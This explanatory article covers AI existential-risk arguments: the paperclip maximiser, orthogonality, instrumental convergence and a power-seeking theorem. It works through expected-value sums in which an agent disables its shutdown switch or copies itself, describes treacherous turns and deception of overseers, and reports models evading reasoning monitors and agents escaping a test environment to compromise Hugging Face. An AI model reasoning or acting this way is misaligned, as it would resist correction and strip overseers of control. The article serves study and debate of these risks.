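# AI existential-risk advocates: the paperclip argument, P(doom) estimates and the range of views

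## What is AI existential risk, and who warns about it?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or leave people in a future permanently and drastically worse than the one they could have had. A loose community of researchers, company staff, academics and campaigners considers this one of the most serious problems humanity faces. Several of the community's best-known members run or work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many other AI researchers think the danger is remote, or that discussing it distracts from harm AI already does.

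The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in a 2002 essay. He called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". So permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A plague that killed half the world's population would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one.

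### The main terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower and vaguer threshold, roughly human ability across cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as outperforming humans in most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The exact threshold may not matter much for safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

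Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment concerns whether a system tries to do its assigned task, including working out what the person who assigned it meant. Value alignment concerns whether it keeps to general principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or a situation is unlike anything in its training. For example, a system with good goal alignment but poor value alignment would competently carry out a cruel order.

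The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a state in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. In active loss of control, a system undermines human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers while it carries out a long plan. The system would need the ability to do this, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the chance. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose their own authority, without any system working against them. Either kind could end in disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's say over its future, with or without mass death.

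In cases of misuse, such as a terrorist getting an AI model's help with a pathogen, the model has obeyed and the person is at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it counts loss of control as a malfunction. The distinction is useful, but Pachocki expects it to blur, because a capable agent trained and instructed to do harm may go well beyond what its operator wanted. The researcher Michael Nielsen raises a more basic objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he locates the danger in the raw power that superintelligence would confer and in easier access to dangerous technology. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible. Two people can therefore disagree about the chance of catastrophe simply because only one of them counts misuse.

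### What most advocates believe

Most people who take the risk seriously believe that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, that nobody knows how to align it reliably, that competition pushes developers to hurry, and that a failure may be irreversible. Their concern depends on these beliefs together, because if alignment were easy, superintelligence would not be a catastrophe, and if failures were recoverable, not knowing how to align it would be an ordinary engineering problem. Advocates also have to explain why a misaligned system would be deadly and not just useless. They usually illustrate this with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity as a side effect of making paperclips.

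People argue less about whether superintelligence is possible than about whether it is near. The fast route to it is AI that does AI research, because each generation of systems could then help build a better one. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees agreed that such recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies.

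Broader samples have been even more doubtful. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the systems of late 2026. In September, as Axios reported, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were speaking openly of the arrival of AGI. Doubts about reaching human level now look weaker. Takeoff speed, which is how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it, remains in dispute.

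The claim that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence starts from how developers make AI. They repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line, so the result is, in Pachocki's phrase, "grown more than designed". He describes two main methods developers then use to instil good conduct. They can reward behaviour that fits a written specification, which works well in the average case but depends on training having covered the situations that matter. They can also steer the model towards the well-behaved patterns in the text it learned from, but intensive, goal-driven training later on can teach the model to distort its good-sounding reasoning to serve the goal.

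Monitoring might catch problems that training misses. OpenAI's main approach has been to read the step-by-step reasoning that its models write out as they work. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can now do much more without writing it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

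These admissions carry some weight because they come from people whose employers sell the products, but they don't show that the problem can't be solved. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released that month, significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.

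Few people deny the competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the same pressure as a reason to carry on, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Critics question the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology firms have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory third-party audits. A company can slow down by itself to some extent. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether a firm could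 keep that up for a year while its rivals carried on.

Irreversibility is the hardest of these beliefs to test, because a full test would require losing control. People who hold this belief think a system able to take control from people could also stop them taking it back, so developers could not learn from the failure as aircraft engineers learn from a crash. People who doubt this tend to expect AI to improve gradually and to fail in small ways first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind doesn't settle the question, but it shows that someone who expects gradual progress can still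 become alarmed.

### Where the concern came from

The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised similar fears. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, made the argument that later writers built on. Good wrote in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good did not call for action, and hardly anyone else did for decades.

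Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, made AI existential risk a cause. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years he concluded that superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and he redirected the institute to work on that problem. He explained his reasoning in hundreds of blog essays and in 2009 started LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason better. Its regulars, who call themselves rationalists, developed much of the vocabulary the field still uses.

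Bostrom brought the same ideas into academia. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the argument to scientists and executives who had never read a rationalist forum. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort and donations do the most good, supplied money and recruits. Many effective altruists reason that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters more than most other causes. Some scholars of existential risk object that the word "potential" in Bostrom's definition brings in a utilitarian and techno-utopian view of what the future is for. A person can reject that view and still fear extinction.

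The AI companies took up the concern early, in part because some of their founders shared it. Christiano and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. Jan Leike, then co-leader of OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (July 2023) that the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 after both leaders left, and Leike joined Anthropic.

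Some academic computer scientists later came to accept the argument, but others still reject it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had argued for years that the field was building systems on a mistaken model of how to give machines goals. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, began to warn the public. LeCun rejects the argument.

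### The community now

Independent researchers work mostly in small nonprofits. The most pessimistic of these is MIRI, which considers extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development. *The Problem*, its introduction to the subject, opens with the AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can. Safety staff inside the companies usually hold less extreme views and know the systems more closely. Their position is awkward, and some leave. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers move closer to the companies. According to Semafor, Christiano announced in the same week that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks.

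Others who warn about the risk include academics such as Russell, Hinton and Bengio, and forecasters who try to estimate the dates and probabilities of AI milestones. Campaigners press for regulation or a halt. The Future of Life Institute, for example, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and another in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Commentators present the argument to a wider audience in newsletters and podcasts. These groups overlap a good deal and share many friends and funders, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Their estimates of P(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from around 10% to over 90%.

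People who warn about existential risk are not typical of AI researchers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing about AI most worried them, 3% gave an answer about existential risk and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at just under 11%. Respondents could name only one top worry, so those who gave other answers may also worry about existential risk, but the results suggest that most researchers were not thinking about extinction at the time.

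### The statement of May 2023

AI existential-risk advocates agree most widely on a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, and it recommends no policy. The organisers kept it short because, according to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also wanted each signatory to know how many others shared that concern.

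Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the AI extinction statement by the day of its release. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic, who lead those companies, as well as Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did people with no obvious stake in AI, such as the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

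Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that recent advances might have made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that this made it a global priority. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They added that the executives who had signed were best placed to gain power from the technology, and that the regulations they proposed would entrench them. This charge of self-interest applies more to Altman than to an emeritus professor like Hellman.

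Lazar and colleagues' sharpest point was a dilemma for the signatories of the 2023 sentence. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was distant, harms already under way deserved more attention. Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signatories thought it was distant. That was reasonable in 2023, but it fits the people at the leading companies much less well now. In July 2026, Amodei and at least four other signatories of the 2023 sentence signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI capabilities may soon exceed anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, which is far less than shutting down the data centres. This time the signatories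 included Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

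## What is the paperclip maximiser meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is the best-known account of how a machine that nobody built to kill people would come to do so, which the 2023 extinction statement did not explain. Even without any hostility towards people, the system would destroy them because their bodies and everything they live on are matter it could turn into paperclips, and because they might try to stop it.

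### Bostrom's version and Yudkowsky's version

Bostrom published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short conference paper that he described as a cartoonish sketch. He first uses paperclips to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to revolt, he writes, or it might have a completely arbitrary goal such as making paperclips and resist every attempt to change that goal. Later he describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the machine starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

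The paper concludes that the safest course seemed to be building a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which may surprise people who know Bostrom as a pessimist. He thought a superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. He meant the paperclips as a reason to choose the machine's goal well. He was also confident that a machine with a friendly goal would keep it, because he reasoned that a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

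His book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes the example in a longer list of ways to fail, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* summarises. In "perverse instantiation", the AI does what people asked in a way they would hate, such as manipulating their facial muscles when told to make them smile. In "infrastructure profusion", it converts everything within reach into equipment for its goal. The paperclip maximiser belongs in this second category, as does an older example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes over Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians using AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026 without computers on that scale. Paperclips are the better illustration because there are always more to make, whereas a proof can be finished.

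Yudkowsky believes he thought of the paperclips first. He posted about a machine devoted to making endless paperclips to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists, on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but must have written it earlier, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his about paperclips, but apparently nobody did.

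The two men also disagree about the lesson. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the story to be about an AI that people had told to make paperclips. That would be a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people aim for one goal and the system ends up with another that looks arbitrary to them. In 2018 he described an effectively random goal that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happened to satisfy best. The objects are tiny because a system that scores one point per object can make more of them from the same matter if each is smaller. LessWrong now calls the imagined system a squiggle maximiser so that readers don't assume its makers wanted what it produces.

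Yudkowsky's surviving message from 2003 contains nothing about molecules or a goal going astray, so it neither confirms nor refutes his memory of what he meant. The two versions differ only in where the bad goal comes from, and it is simplest to treat them as separate examples. Bostrom's fits cases where someone gives a capable agent an instruction or a measure of success that leaves out something important. Yudkowsky's is closer to how developers make AI systems now, because they train a system towards a goal and can't write the goal into it directly.

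### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources.
3. Decisive advantage: some AI system will become capable enough to get its way whatever people do.
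4. Missing values: that system's final goal will give little or no weight to what humans need.
5. Conclusion: the system will take what people need in order to live or to govern themselves, and they will be unable to stop it.

Bostrom named and defended orthogonality and instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), found a further thesis implicit in the paper and traced the danger to tricks of means-end reasoning that "are not benign". Orthogonality and convergence are claims about possible agents, which philosophers can debate without knowing how anyone will build AI. Someone can accept both claims and still think a catastrophe unlikely, because the argument also depends on decisive advantage and missing values, which are predictions about systems that people will actually build.

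### Why intelligence would not guarantee good goals

Bostrom uses "intelligent" narrowly, to mean skilled at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Orthogonality sounds wrong to many people because they use the word to mean something close to "wise". A final goal is whatever an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He allows for some gaps, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

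Bostrom's main reason for the orthogonality thesis is that an agent can search for the best plan for any goal. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that finds the best strategy for whatever objective it is given. The objective is a separate part that could be replaced without changing the agent's reasoning. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations, but Armstrong argued that physically possible agents could also have more or less arbitrary goals.

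Some people, once including Yudkowsky, expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is right and then do it. Yudkowsky (1998) told Bostrom by email that if something truly was the moral thing to do, the same reasoning would bind superintelligent beings. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain of this, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Yudkowsky later changed his mind. In a statement of the argument published by Econlib (2016), he asserts that "moral internalism is false", meaning that an agent can recognise a moral truth without acting on it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied that he agreed AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge.

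Bostrom's version does not depend on that claim about morality. He grants that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, but argues that a system could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, but argues that the man could still be extremely good at planning.

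None of this makes a brilliant paperclip maximiser likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns only what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence any particular goal, kind or otherwise, might be hard in practice. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, uses a form of orthogonality to argue against the danger. He says that being smart "is not the same as wanting something", so there is no reason to expect intelligent machines to want to take over. His argument assumes that machines could want power only for its own sake, whereas instrumental convergence is the claim that they would also want it as a means to other goals.

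### The means that most goals have in common

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, listed these means in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his favourite example was a chess robot, which he warned would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources unless its designers were very careful. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that a system whose goal is to play good chess should avoid being turned off, because it would play no chess once off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, and that some audience members had objected angrily.

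Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom preferred to speak of instrumental goals, because "drive" suggests an urge that an agent feels and struggles with. He noted that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. His 2012 paper covers much of the same material as Omohundro's and adds exceptions.

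An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own life. But software can copy itself, and an agent with copies elsewhere may not care what happens to any one machine.

Bostrom considers it even more basic for an agent to keep its final goal unchanged. A paperclip maximiser would judge any change by its current goal, so it would normally refuse to become a staple maximiser, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It might still agree to a change in special cases. For example, it could make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal.

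Most agents would also benefit from becoming more intelligent and better informed, because they would make better decisions. This is not always worth the effort. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then fixes itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. The incentive is strongest for an agent with open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Better technology is useful for similar reasons, as long as it is worth the resources needed to develop it.

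The last item, resources, matters most to the paperclip story. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to expect a machine with no rivals to stop accumulating at some modest level, as people often do when they are comfortable. With advanced enough technology, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any goal. Space probes that copy themselves would also make expansion easy, since the agent would need to build only one successful probe. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers to plan with. Omohundro was blunter about how a system might get resources that already belong to someone. His *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He added that the same drive would have some good effects, such as better ways of using solar and fusion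 energy.

Bostrom allows important exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather and use resources, or for one that faces equally powerful competitors. He admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other superintelligences would change the reasoning. He claims only that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue these means, across a wide range of goals and situations.

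### Why the agent would need an advantage, and the wrong goal

A weak paperclip maximiser has the same reasons to seize resources as a strong one, but people would stop it if it tried, so it does better by trading and obeying. The argument therefore depends on the system having what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, so that any attempt to stop it would fail. In 2003 he thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, because of its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. He also thought the step from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. He wrote that even a system confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, and cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment as preliminary evidence. That evidence was thin because a human played the AI.

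Good behaviour during testing would not prove that an AI system was safe. Bostrom illustrates this with a story in *Superintelligence*, reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. For years, smarter AI systems have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a new system in isolation, find it cooperative and release it, with fatal results. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to win and acts on its real goal. The AI need not have planned this from the start. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it might do useful work for years, until it becomes clever enough to realise that it could achieve that goal by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

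The premise about missing values has the least support in these early works. Bostrom told his publisher, Oxford University Press, that "most possible final goals, it seems" would have implications like those of making paperclips. An agent pursuing such a goal would have reason to remove people who might switch it off, and it could use the atoms in their bodies. That may be true of most possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counted grains of sand than one with human values. This was plausible when people imagined writing an AI's goal as a line of code, but it is much less obvious for today's models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue a goal.

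Advocates' second reason is that even a goal close to what people want can leave out something they need. LessWrong's entry gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to eliminate cancer, which it achieves by vaporising everyone who could get it. On this view, a powerful optimiser would sacrifice anything its goal left out whenever doing so helped achieve the goal.

### A worked example

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the agent by how it chooses. Given two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. Suppose such an agent expects to make 1,000 clips if it runs undisturbed, but there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off before it makes any. Its expected output is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 clips. It could also secure itself against shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another computer, using time and materials that would otherwise have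 made 50 clips. It would then expect to make 950, so it chooses to secure itself.

If the agent makes staples instead, the numbers and the choice stay the same. Nobody has given either agent an instinct for survival. It also doesn't matter whether the owners plan to switch the clip-maker off or turn it into a staple-maker, because it expects no clips either way.

In general, if the agent expects to make N clips when undisturbed, the chance of shutdown is p and securing itself means giving up c clips, it does better to secure itself whenever N − c is greater than (1 − p) × N. This simplifies to c being less than p × N, which here is 200 clips. The limit rises with the size of the project, so an agent that expected to make a million clips would give up as many as 200,000 to avoid the same 20% risk.

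The choice is easy to reverse, as these variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | If it leaves the switch alone | If it tries to secure itself | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 800 clips | 950 clips | Secure itself |
| Securing itself costs 250 clips | 800 clips | 750 clips | Leave the switch alone |
| After a shutdown, the owners would run a replacement that makes 900 clips | 980 clips | 950 clips | Leave the switch alone |
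| The attempt fails 30% of the time, and the owners then switch it off at once | 800 clips | 665 clips | Leave the switch alone |
| Its goal is to be as likely as possible to make at least 100 clips, and it has made them before any shutdown | Success already certain | Success already certain | No difference |

*Superintelligence* notes that an AI may be indifferent to whether it survives if it expects its programmers to build another with a similar goal. The replacement case illustrates this. The agent's goal is to have clips, not to survive, so it gives up a little safety to save the 50 clips.

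If an attempt to disable the switch can fail, the agent's choice depends on its ability. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 800/950, or about 84%. An agent whose chance rose from 70% to 90% would therefore switch from leaving the switch alone to disabling it, even though its goal had not changed. This is a simple example of a treacherous turn, because tests on the weaker agent would not have shown that it would later disable the switch.

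Bostrom doubts that a limited goal, such as making at least 100 clips, avoids the problem. He considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent with nothing better to do keeps checking and acquiring the resources to do so. In the example above, an agent that was only 99.9% sure of its 100 clips would again have a small reason to stay switched on. A small penalty for effort could remove that reason. *Superintelligence 12* also suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil.

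A participant in the reading group's discussion suggested simply telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The participant argued that anyone who could specify "ten paperclips" to a machine could specify the rest. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's version of the story, in which programmers write down the wrong goal, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's, in which the system does not end up with the goal its makers specified.

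In all these sums, people appear only as the source of the 20% risk. If the agent could secure itself only by cutting off a hospital's power, it would still compare 950 with 800. If it counted the harm to the patients as equal to losing 160 clips, the 950 would fall to 790, and it would leave the switch alone. But if it expected to make a million clips, the same concern for the patients would make no difference, because the 20% risk would mean an expected loss of 200,000 clips. So a system that cares a little about people might be safe when the stakes are small but dangerous when they are large.

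### Common misreadings

According to LessWrong's entry, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because people don't have strong feelings about paperclips, as they would about curing cancer or winning a war. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky predicts that a paperclip manufacturer will destroy the world. The objection that no sensible company would give an AI this goal therefore misses the point, and in Yudkowsky's version no company gives the AI that goal.

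Another common objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know that people didn't want this many paperclips. It would, but knowing this wouldn't change its goal. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence 12* about the machine that makes people smile, whose goal is to produce smiles, not to do what its programmers had in mind. Similarly, people still eat dessert even though they know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because it once helped their ancestors survive.

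The story involves no malice either. As Yudkowsky put it, the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Similarly, a builder can drain a pond and kill the frogs in it without disliking them. Because a system could harm people without resenting them, advocates are not reassured that today's models seem friendly and show no sign of resentment.

The machine does not have to be conscious either. Saying that it "wants" paperclips means only that it reliably picks the actions it expects to produce more of them. In the mailing-list discussion of March 2003, Yudkowsky's own example of a hostile superintelligence was AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI with limited computing time and program length. He described AIXI-tl as nonsentient.

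## Does the instrumental-convergence argument hold up?

Critics mostly attack the steps that follow the orthogonality thesis rather than the thesis itself, which, as Bostrom stated it, is a claim about what is logically possible and so is hard to refute and predicts very little. Some deny that AI systems have goals. Others allow that they might, but doubt that most goals lead to power-seeking, that training would produce dangerous goals, or that any system could get far enough ahead of people to act on them.

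### Do AI systems want anything?

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, used to think that AI could not want to kill everyone because it was not clear that it could want anything. He said so to Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls this a "layer-1" argument, meaning one that occurs to people when they first consider a subject and that has had a standard answer for years. He suspects that the recording was never released because most of the arguments he gave Yudkowsky were of this kind.

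Gowers changed his mind by settling on a definition of a want as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which a system has as a result of its training. The blogger Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, compares this to saying that a cat wants to come in because it is scratching at the door. Gowers splits the risk into three factors: the chance that AI has wants, the chance that those wants include killing people, and the chance that it could then kill them. He puts the first at "basically 100%", citing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Someone who agrees with him on that factor but puts each of the others at 10% gets a risk of 1%. Gowers is too uncertain to recommend any particular figure.

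His definition is very broad, though. A thermostat meets it, because somebody could reasonably describe its behavior as fulfilling an aim, but thermostats don't resist their owners. The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. It doubts the earlier step, that people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

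Chess engines are a good test because they plan very well towards a goal, and Omohundro's main example was a chess robot. An article from the newsletter Human Progress points out that no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. This refutes any claim that skilled pursuit of a goal is enough to make a machine protect itself. But a chess engine searches only through chess moves, and its model of the world includes the board but not its own power switch. If programmers added a position in which someone turns the engine off, counted it as a failure to win, and added a move that prevents it, even a simple search algorithm would play that move. To protect itself, a system therefore needs a model of the world that includes its own shutdown, and some way to affect it. A language model that runs commands on a computer can have both.

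Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that AI has no such history, so a machine would want power only if somebody built it to. But the clip-maker in the worked example had no survival instinct and still gave up 50 clips to protect itself. LeCun's better argument is for a different design, in which systems plan towards an objective within fixed guardrails. A developer who could write down a reliable objective and reliable guardrails would avoid most of the problem. Today's developers can't, because they train good behaviour into a network and then test whether the training worked. LeCun's argument is therefore a reason to build a different kind of AI, but it doesn't make current systems safe.

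*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper, defends something close to LeCun's view. It argues that a machine can learn new beliefs, but that new desires must come from existing desires or an outside influence. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, would therefore never start to care about anything beyond its games, however well it played. This is a good argument against stories in which a narrow program spontaneously develops its own goals. It is less reassuring about companies that deliberately train general agents, because the company is the outside influence. MIRI considers goal-directed behaviour very likely in a superintelligence because companies want systems that can finish long, difficult projects, and a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles for months is hard to distinguish from one pursuing a goal.

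### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Bostrom and Omohundro argued in words that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave the claim a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. They asked whether the worry came from imagining AI as human, as LeCun and others had suggested, or from the structure of the choices an agent faces.

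A small decision tree shows the idea.

```
Start
├── accept shutdown ──> Off (permanent)
└── stay on ──> Junction
                ├──> Room A (permanent)
                ├──> Room B (permanent)
                └──> Room C (permanent)
```

The agent ends up permanently either off or in one of three rooms. Suppose that it is patient, so only the final outcome matters to it, and that a goal is a score for each of the four outcomes. The scores 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be assigned in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18, so in those cases the agent does better by staying on. Any four different scores would give the same result, and the argument doesn't assume that the agent likes being on.

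The proof takes any goal for which Off is the best place and swaps the scores of Off and Room A, so that Room A becomes the best place and the agent should stay on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and the goals that favour Room B or Room C add to the number that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote among all the rearrangements of a goal, which shutdown cannot win. They prove that the same result holds in much more complicated environments, as long as the options down one path include a copy of the options down the other. If the larger path also has useful extra options, more rearrangements favour it than the smaller path for some goals, and at least as many do for every goal.

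They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging over goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

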